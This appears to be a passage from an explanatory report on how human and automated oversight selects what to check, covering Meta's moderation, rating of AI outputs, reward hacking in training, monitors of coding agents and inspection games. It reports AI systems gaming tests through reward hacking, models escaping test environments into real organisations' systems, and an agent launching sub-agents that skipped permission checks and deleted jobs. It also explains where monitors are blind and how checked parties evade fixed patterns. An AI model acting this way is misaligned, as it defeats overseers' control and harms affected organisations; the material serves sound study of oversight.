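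Makhijani and colleagues also used QUEST to plan human checks on the classifiers. The system sent people a sample of the content that classifiers had identified, chosen by type, view count and whether the violation score was below a threshold. Larger samples reduced errors on high-severity content. But the sample isn't a random audit, because it concentrates on borderline cases, and it won't include posts that no classifier noticed, like the teenager's photo.

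The published charts use simulated data and don't show the actual scales, so they are better evidence of the choices involved than of the size of the effects. Facebook may also have changed its system since 2021.

### Who judges the post

A moderator may never see the classmate's report. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes language models that remove items from review queues when the models are highly confident that the content doesn't break the rules. This gives moderators more time for likely violations, but a model that has no information about the nickname could remove the report from the queue with high confidence.

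Language models also make a growing share of the decisions. By June 2026 they had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to reach at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year. It says its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Both could be true, because average accuracy can improve while results in some languages get worse.

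A wrongful restriction does more harm to some accounts than to others. On 17 October 2026, a national day of action, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes and blamed its automated systems. The same month, during Brazil's presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the candidates' advertising accounts within two hours. Offering this kind of quick human review requires someone to decide which accounts deserve it.

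### Cross-check and the accounts on Meta's list

Meta had long kept a list of such accounts under a programme called cross-check. When its systems or moderators identified a violation by an ordinary user, Meta usually removed the post at once, but a post from a listed account stayed up until people had reviewed it again. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined this arrangement in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*.

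Meta had good reason to want a second review, because it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. But it selected many of the users on its second-review list for business reasons. Business partners and government leaders had clear ways to get on the list, while journalists and civil society groups did not, even though their posts may matter more for human rights.

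The list therefore made wrongful removal less likely for the users on it, but left real violations up for longer. Reviewers of listed users' posts could apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions for newsworthy content that ordinary moderators couldn't use. Their decisions took more than five days on average, partly because the programme selected more posts than they could handle. If the teenager had been a celebrity on the list, the photo could have stayed up that long after Meta identified it as a violation.

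Meta told the Oversight Board that it generally considered wrongly removing posts covered by cross-check worse than letting violating posts get extra views, because of the "perception of censorship". It did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. To find out how much ordinary users lose without cross-check, Meta could send a random sample of their flagged posts through it and count how many it would restore.

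The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta prioritize users whose expression matters for human rights over its business partners, publish the criteria for the list, and hide serious violations during the extra review. Since late 2021, cross-check has also covered some posts because of their content, regardless of who posted them. Meta renamed the list-based part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

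### Appeals and the requirement for human involvement

If Meta removes the photo, the teenager can appeal. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a platform's decision, and people who reported a post can complain if it stays up. Platforms can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The rule applies only to complaints, so software may still make the initial decision to remove the photo without anyone looking at it.

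How closely a person must examine each complaint is debatable. A moderator who approves whatever answer a model suggests might satisfy the wording of Article 20 but would add little. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whom Meta had wrongly banned could often appeal only to more AI. Handling an EU user's appeal without any staff involvement would conflict with that article.

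Even a careful reviewer needs to know the context. The Commission also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users explain an appeal or attach evidence. Under its new commitments, Meta has to allow both when users challenge a removal. The teenager could then claim that the nickname was affectionate, and the reviewer would at least know that the case depended on whether it was. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Granting of statuses and certification*, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

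### What reports and classifiers each miss

Users report only what they see and object to. In a private group that trades stolen intimate pictures, everyone who sees a post may want it there. Someone looking for tips on hiding an eating disorder probably won't report the person who offers them, and a victim of sexual blackmail may be too ashamed to tell anyone. A classifier can work without user reports, so it may be the only way to find such posts.

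Classifiers are weaker when the words are new or the meaning depends on who is involved. Makhijani and colleagues give bullying as an example of a violation that needs human judgement. Translation errors can add to the problem. During Brazil's election, President Lula's campaign said Meta's software had translated a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" as "future president". A moderator who relied on that translation would have taken the comment to mean the opposite.

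The proactive rate, a common statistic, leaves out violations that neither classifiers nor users find. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of violations the company acted on that classifiers found before users reported them. Makhijani and colleagues cite figures from 2020 in which the rate for hate speech on Facebook was about 95 percent. If the monitor in the running example found 19 of the 100 faults and users reported 1 more, the proactive rate would also be 95 percent, with 80 faults still undiscovered.

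Comparing user reports with the monitor's flags can give a rough estimate of the monitor's recall. Suppose there are 100 faults. The monitor flags 80 of them, and users report 20, of which the monitor has flagged 16, or 80 percent. If the monitor does equally well on unreported faults, the estimated total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, which is correct. But users may report mainly blatant faults that the monitor also finds easily. If it had flagged 19 of the 20 reported faults, the same calculation would give a total of about 84 and suggest that only 3 faults had escaped both users and the monitor, when the true number was 19.

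### Meta's switch to user reports in January 2025

Meta moved part of its moderation from classifiers to users in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said filters that had looked for any violation would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting. It would also require higher confidence from the filters before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

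Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried about this change than about the end of the company's fact-checking programme. The article listed self-harm, bullying and harassment among the affected areas. The change would make little difference to the teenager's photo, which a classifier would probably have missed anyway. It matters more for obvious abuse that a classifier could recognise but nobody reports. Meta said it would still proactively hide bullying from teenagers.

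Meta's figures suggest that mistakes fell. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

A platform can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75 wrongful removals but leaves up 425 violations it would previously have removed. Meta acted on less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025.

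The precision of removals is more informative, because removing fewer posts doesn't by itself improve it. Meta estimates precision by having people recheck a sample of removed posts, according to its *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That looks better than the 80 to 90 percent implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the two measures may not cover the same removals. Neither measure covers violations that Meta left up.

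For those, Meta publishes prevalence, which it measures by views, as Pinterest does. It reported little change in most categories, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07 percent | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09 percent | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
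| Second quarter of 2025 | A further increase | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20 percent | New reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16 percent | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21 percent | Real-world events |

The measured share of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes part of the early increase to its effort to reduce mistakes, which is fairly good evidence that people saw more violent content as a result. But the largest jump came when Meta changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so the figures don't show how much exposure actually rose.

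They also can't isolate the effect of relying on user reports. Around the same time, Meta switched off some error-prone classifiers, improved others, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It later used language models to find more violations, and credits this for a fall in nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08 percent of views. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would also help measure prevalence in later reports, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

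The digital-rights organisation SMEX argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because Meta had also changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech. The prevalence figure counts views of content that breaks Meta's current rules, so a post that no longer breaks them drops out even if as many people see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson's *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026). That could be true even if Meta's own measure stayed flat.

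A randomised trial would have separated these causes better. Meta could have kept using classifiers to detect less severe violations in a random half of posts and relied on user reports for the other half. Reviewers could then have labelled samples from both halves under the same rules, without knowing which half each post came from.

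## Oversight of AI systems during training and in use

People often rate a language model's outputs while its developers are training it. A rater might see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers can then train a second model to predict these choices and use its scores to reward far more answers than people could read. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the language model will learn to give confident wrong answers.

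Rating gets harder as models take on harder work. Few people can spot a loophole in a 40-page contract, for example. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that help people judge AI work that is too long or too hard to judge unaided. One method gives the rater an AI assistant that points out possible flaws. If the assistant reports that clause 31 contradicts clause 8, the rater can compare those two clauses instead of reading all 40 pages.

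The rater is then doing downstream human verification within a single document, because a machine has chosen where to look. The rater may miss a flaw that the assistant doesn't mention, just as a reviewer may miss a fault in an unflagged record, and may still misjudge the flaws it does mention.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple kinds of AI help. In both studies, people without specialist knowledge chose between two answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Neither kind of help pointed out specific flaws, so the results bear only indirectly on AI critics that do.

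In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with an OpenAI model from 2023. Half also read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each possible answer. Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy, but this had no significant effect.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55 percent |
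| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69 percent |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73 percent |
| The model alone | 75 percent |

The chat helped people, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. The model got one of each person's questions wrong, 192 in total, and people answered 72 of those correctly. But they also got wrong roughly 100 questions that the model had answered correctly.

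In 40 of the 72 successes, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. Catching contradictions won't help much against a model that is consistently wrong.

The two arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. But people who had read them moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, it matters for oversight, where the reviewer's main job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

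The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they stated how likely each answer was, read a long answer from GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of AI-generated questions to look into, ranked by priority. This is fairly close to having an assistant tell reviewers where to look.

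The list didn't help. People with the list got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. That difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom in how long they spent. The list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its questions would usefully guide a non-expert.

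Doing research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An answer can contain five true statements and a wrong conclusion, so someone who looks up the statements will find five reasons to trust it. Automation bias may have added to the effect.

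Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and got 73 percent right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that reviewers could answer independently and an expert could then look at the questions where they and the AI disagree. People who have already seen the AI's answer can't provide this check. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two would agree on about 62 percent of the questions, and 89 percent of those shared answers would be right. The real figure would probably be lower than 89 percent because some questions are hard for both people and machines.

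An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Some of the success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. The models in these studies are now old, and a newer one would make fewer errors, but those errors would probably be harder to catch.

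### Using strong checks where cheating pays

Developers can also train models with automatic checks instead of human ratings, such as by rewarding a coding model whenever its program passes some tests. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, the model might supply its own easy tests. A stronger check can catch this but may cost too much to run on every program.

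Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out which programs should get the stronger check. That check was also automatic in their experiments, but a team with too few human reviewers must make the same choice. This method tries to change what the model learns, whereas the selective auditing described earlier limits the share of errors that escape.

The training method they studied, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares them with each other. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely in future, and those below it become less likely. A hack therefore gains most when few other answers in its group pass the tests. In a group of K answers of which k pass, each passing answer gets a push, called its *advantage*, of:

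√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

The value of a strong check is the amount by which it reduces the push towards hacks. Let μ₀ be the expected push towards hacks in a group that nobody checks, and μ₁ the expected push after a check of all k passing answers. Then:

value per check = (μ₀ − μ₁) / k

Suppose that a group's passing answers are either all hacks or all genuine, with a 50 percent chance of each. For groups of 16, the formulas give:

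| Answers that pass | Push towards each one | Value per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

These values also depend on how a hack is scored once the check has caught it. Li and colleagues give a caught hack the reward 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. With a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, a caught hack gets −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks, training then pushes the model away from them as strongly as it would have pushed towards them had the check missed them. If caught hacks were scored as ordinary failures, every answer in such a group would have the same score and the model would learn nothing from that group.

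The method checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out. A theorem shows that this leaves the smallest expected push towards hacks in a batch of answers, under these assumptions:

- The competing methods also check whole groups and choose them only by the number of passes or by chance.
- Every caught hack gets the same reward.
- The likely mix of hacks and genuine answers in a group depends only on how many answers pass.
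- The value per check is never negative and doesn't rise with the number of passes.

The proof is similar to the argument for packing a bag with whatever is worth most per kilogram. The last assumption can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where many answers pass. In the example above, suppose the chance that the passing answers are hacks is 10 percent in groups with one pass and 90 percent in groups with 12. A check is then worth about 0.05 in the first group type and 0.06 in the second, so it would be a mistake to check the groups with the fewest passes first.

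Li and colleagues tested the method on a small model that was learning to solve programming problems. About a quarter of its answers were already hacks when the test began. Each method in this table used the same penalty and could check a third of the passing answers:

| What got the strong check | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 training steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 percent |
| Single answers at random | 46–56 percent |
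| Whole groups at random | 36–52 percent |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to zero |

The ranges cover three training runs. The successful method also used about half as many checks as the random ones, because the budget shrank as fewer hacks passed the tests. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of its checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent for random groups. This lead was modest, but the hacks it found were also the ones training would have reinforced most. In a second environment, with a different small model, late hacking was 0.08 percent with this method and 50 percent with random groups, though the random version had only one run.

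The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but scored caught hacks as ordinary failures, 46 percent of answers late in training were hacks, compared with 0.04 percent under the heavier penalty. The method also failed when the researchers could check only a tenth of the passing answers. In two such runs, 40 and 45 percent of late answers were hacks.

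Inverse-probability weighting gives unbiased estimates in random audits. In the second environment, a version of it also suppressed hacking, but the trained model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems. Li and colleagues attribute much of this kind of loss to random variation in the corrections. A team that only wants to measure how common hacking is could average out that variation over many batches, but in training each noisy correction changes the model.

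The theorem also covers only one batch, and a smaller push towards hacks doesn't always mean less hacking later. One alternative did better on the theorem's measure but worse in training, with 48 percent late hacking compared with 31 percent. The experiments were short and used small models, and the researchers assumed the strong check was reliable. If human reviewers did the checking and kept passing one kind of hack, the model would keep earning rewards for it.

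### Flagged training tasks

People also review the tasks that models train on. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to decide on each one. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them.

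In some cases, human reviewers dismissed a correct flag from the monitor as a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. The team in the running example makes the same kind of error when it dismisses 40 of its 80 flagged faults, but here each error can do more damage because an environment that rewards cheating may do so again every time the model trains on it.

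To see how much damage training on flawed environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. Training on 80 bad environments at once is extreme, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer wrongly dismissed a flag on just one.

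Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag. That seems sensible, because wrongly holding back a good environment mostly causes delay. A second reviewer could also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to find out how often the first reviewers are wrong.

### When employees and a monitor agree

Once a model is in use, its overseers must watch what it does as well as what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on an AI monitor that reviews the coding agents its own staff use. Of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 led to moderate alerts that went to people. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported independently.

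The volume of alerts is manageable. If there were 20 million sessions, people had to look at one in 20,000. The perfect match with employees' reports seems to suggest that the monitor misses very little, and we can use a method called *capture-recapture* to work out when that conclusion would follow.

The earlier comparison of social media users' reports with a monitor's flags used the same method. Here, let n₁ be the number of faults that employees report, n₂ the number that the monitor flags, and the overlap the number on both lists:

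estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap

If the monitor flagged every fault that employees reported, the overlap equals n₁ and the estimated total is n₂, so the monitor appears to have found every fault. The formula needs confirmed faults on both lists, so OpenAI could use 1,000 for n₂ only if every alert was correct.

The estimate is reliable only if employees and the monitor catch faults independently. Suppose 80 of the 100 faults in the running example are conspicuous, such as an agent deleting someone's files, and 20 are subtle. The monitor flags all the conspicuous faults and none of the subtle ones, and employees report 10 faults, all conspicuous. The formula then estimates 10 × 80 / 10 = 80 faults in total, so the monitor's recall appears to be 100 percent when it is 80 percent.

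A much worse monitor could get the same perfect score. If it caught only the 8 most obvious faults, and employees reported 4 of those and no others, the estimated total would be 8, even though the other 92 faults would be on neither list.

The size of this error depends on how closely the two chances of detection move together. Let m be the chance that the monitor flags a particular fault and e the chance that an employee reports it. With N faults in total, the estimate will be roughly:

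N / (1 + covariance of m and e / (average m × average e))

In the first example, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 and the covariance is 0.02, which gives 100 / 1.25 = 80. The covariance is zero if the two are independent. It is positive if people notice the same faults that the monitor finds easily, which seems likely for coding agents. An employee will probably notice a deleted folder but not an unnecessary copy of a password file.

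Even independent reports provide little evidence if there are only a few of them. If employees report 5 faults and the monitor has flagged all 5, its recall could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they report 50 and it has flagged all 50, the lower limit is 94 percent.

OpenAI could not easily fill the gap with a random audit. If people checked 1,000 of 20 million unflagged sessions and found no faults, up to about 60,000 sessions could still have them, by the rule of three. Planting faults would be more informative, as long as some were too subtle for an employee to notice. Such tests matter especially for *AI control*, the design of safeguards that should work even if a model is uncooperative, because employees mostly report misbehaviour that is in plain view.

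OpenAI has also built a monitor that follows the whole of a long-running session. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the model can continue. The alert gives the user a better reason to look closely than the routine prompts in the command-approval study, which appeared whether or not anything seemed wrong. The user also knows what they asked for, but if they want the job finished, they may let the model continue too quickly.

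### Anthropic's search for escaped tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company found three incidents in which a model that had been told it was in a simulation had gained access to a real organisation's systems.

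The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, so waiting for complaints would not have worked. Anthropic's staff chose to look because of another company's bad news, which is upstream human selection on a very large scale.

Anthropic chose to search only cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have got online, and relied on AI agents to search quickly. This left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had asked what the 141,006 runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

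Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which included records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these, about 2 percent, which had shown signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, mainly because the search was broad. Finding the four known incidents again is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if they were a fair sample, a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would have a 5 percent chance of finding all four. They probably weren't a fair sample, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. People could have checked a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared, though that sample would almost certainly have missed incidents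 this rare.

### Traffic that never reached a reviewer

Before these cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic generally used automated tools to review only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that the company monitored 0.2 percent of the kind of traffic in which the incidents occurred. If the monitor picked single exchanges at random at that rate, it would have a 63 percent chance of reading at least one exchange in a run of 500, but that exchange might look harmless. At a rate of 2 percent, it would almost certainly read part of such a run.

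Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored some of its internal AI use. ai.rud.is describes one such case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

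The contractor platforms described earlier had a similar gap. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on them, and the system recorded no flags. According to The Next Web, Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

In each of these cases, someone decided what to cover or left an old setting in place before any monitor could raise a flag, so a better monitor would not have helped. Comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of flags might have helped, because 133 million exchanges with no recorded flags would have looked very odd. When Anthropic later had a model reread the contractor platforms' traffic, nearly 400 of the transcripts it flagged came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. A platform with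 that much testing should produce flags regularly.

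## How those being checked adapt to each arrangement

So far, the running example has had 100 faults no matter how people look for them. But people who break rules on purpose respond to checks. A tax evader may stop if audits become more common, or may learn which kinds of return auditors tend to pick, then file a different kind.

### When breaking a rule stops paying

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. Suppose a violator gains g if nobody catches them and loses p if somebody does. Let s be the chance that someone examines the record, and r the chance that the examiner recognises the fault. On average, the violator makes:

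(1 − s × r) × g − s × r × p

This falls to zero when:

s × r = g / (g + p)

If g is 1 and p is 9, breaking the rule has no expected benefit once the chance of getting caught reaches 10 percent. Reviewers who recognise every fault therefore have to examine one record in ten, and those who recognise half have to examine one in five. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for imperfect inspections in the same way. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), violators keep their gain even when caught, so the threshold is g/p. A penalty of 10 there has the same effect as a loss of 9 here.

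These are the losses needed to deter violators in the running example, if reviewers recognise half the faults they see:

| Source of the 1,000 records | Chance that someone examines a faulty record | Chance of getting caught | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 199 |
| Human choice at ten times the base rate | 10 percent | 5 percent | 19 |
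| Monitor's flags | 80 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |

Judged by these average chances, the monitor is by far the best deterrent. But nobody examines the 20 faults it misses, so no penalty will deter someone who knows how to commit that kind. Any fixed pattern of checking has this weakness once people know it. If a tax office audits one firm in ten but only in the capital, its audits won't deter firms elsewhere.

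Inspectors also respond to how often people offend. Suppose a check costs an inspector 1 unit and catching an offender earns 20. Checking breaks even when 5 percent of people offend. If fewer do, inspectors check less and offending becomes attractive again. In equilibrium, 5 percent offend whatever the penalty, and a higher penalty only reduces the number of checks.

Ishikawa and Fontanari call this a paradox and try to resolve it by simulating finite populations in which people copy whoever is doing better. In these simulations, heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from crime both tended to eliminate crime, while moderate penalties worked worst.

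A more practical solution is for the inspector to announce a rate of checking and stick to it even when violations become rare. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership.

### Keeping a visit in reserve

Random timing may not be enough if violators can count the visits. Suppose an inspector can visit a factory only once in three months. The factory would gain 1 from a single illegal discharge, or lose 9 if the inspector came that month. If the inspector is equally likely to pick any of the three months, the factory can wait for the visit and discharge afterwards, which gives it a safe month two times out of three.

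Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives a better schedule. Under his formula, the inspector in this example visits in the first month with probability 1/12. If there was no visit, the inspector visits in the second month with probability 1/11, and otherwise in the third. The inspector therefore visits in the last month ten times out of twelve, and the factory gets a safe month only in the other two. On average, the factory would gain no more by discharging earlier than by waiting. If the inspector commits to such a schedule, the factory complies as long as a visit remains.

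An oversight team could also hide how many checks it has left, or sometimes return soon after a visit.

### Learning where and when people look

Chile bans the sale of hake every September, while the fish reproduce. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's *Slippery Fish* (2022), the government sent inspectors to randomly chosen groups of market vendors and fined offenders $200, about two weeks' earnings. Some groups got visits on a fixed weekly schedule and others on changing days. The researchers sent undercover shoppers to try to buy hake. Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets without inspections. Predictable visits cut it by 6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

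Some vendors also hid their fish in a cooler, and others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, which inspectors often let pass. In inspected groups, 7.2 percent of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2 percent sold hidden hake. No vendors did either in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one.

Visiting twice a week reduced sales by 7 points, and weekly visits by 16. That difference could be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think the extra visits taught vendors how inspectors searched. If so, more visits would raise s and lower r.

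Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan adapted too. Police chiefs there ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. Some areas held every checkpoint at the best place, and others moved them among all three at random. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 35 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. (Their abstract credits rotating checkpoints with a 17 percent fall, but the main text gives this as the average for both kinds. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* puts the fall from rotating checkpoints at 29 percent.)

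The chiefs may well have ranked the places correctly, but their knowledge was less useful once drivers learned which road to avoid. When police held checks more often, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed checkpoints, but not at rotating ones.

A fixed pattern can still deter people elsewhere if they don't know it is fixed. At the end of the campaign, police held one check at the second-best place in every area. In areas where all earlier checkpoints had been at the best place, police caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. That effect wore off after about 39 days.

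Many of the monitors that measure particle pollution in the US run only every third or sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the schedule, so nobody had to work it out. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare days when the monitors were on and off. Around monitors that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and there was no gap around monitors that ran daily. On monitored days, cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

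The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a larger gap. At sites that ran every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on off days, and counting those days would push some areas over the legal limit. The office found no malicious behaviour at any specific site, but it recommended restricting who gets the schedule, and the EPA agreed.

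### Influence, leaks and false reports

Sometimes the organisation being checked controls what gets checked. State and local agencies run the air monitors, and they face costly requirements if their air fails the standard. The EPA Office of Inspector General warned that they could switch monitors off when they expect bad air. At sites meant to run every day, pollution was about 4 percent higher when the monitors were off, though ordinary breakdowns might explain some of that. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) propose a test for missing data on days when a local government's own alerts predicted bad air.

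Selection lists can also leak. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, planned to inspect, and altered past audit work before the inspectors saw it. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over this and over cheating on training exams. Choosing the audits at random would not have helped, because the lists would still have leaked.

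Bribery can have a similar effect. If an official takes money to skip one firm, s drops to zero for that firm while the overall audit rate hardly changes. Officials can also weaken enforcement more openly. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to penalise nurses who neglected their duties, which worked at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials undermined it. A regulator can make this harder by drawing cases in front of witnesses and having a separate team recheck some of the cases officials skipped.

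A group of outsiders can influence what gets checked by filing false complaints. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had submitted hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and critics of the government. If a platform ranks posts by how many people report them, such a group can choose what moderators read and delay genuine complaints. The platform could give less weight to people whose earlier reports were wrong, but it would need to avoid penalising honest users who misunderstood a rule.

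### Getting past a monitor's score

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives people a reason to stay just below that amount. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2015 to evading this rule. Prosecutors said he took out $952,000 in 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each. A monitor could catch this by adding up the withdrawals, but not by checking each one separately.

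In the running example, a violator might aim for a score just below the monitor's threshold. If violators gain 1 when they escape detection and lose 9 when caught, reviewers who recognise half the faults would have to examine a fifth of the records in that range to deter them. That means 800 extra checks for the 4,000 unflagged records with the highest scores, and violators could respond by aiming lower. The team could also vary the threshold unpredictably, so that no score just below its usual level is safe.

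People can also adjust what they report to satisfy a score. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research on Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenues. Firms corrected their revenues but also raised their reported costs, so their tax bills stayed about the same. Suppose a firm had declared $100,000 in revenue and $80,000 in costs, and the authority discovers that its revenue was $150,000. The firm can correct the revenue and claim $130,000 in costs, which leaves its taxable profit at $20,000. A score based on mismatched revenue, like part of the one in Senegal, would then not flag the firm, so someone would have to check its costs.

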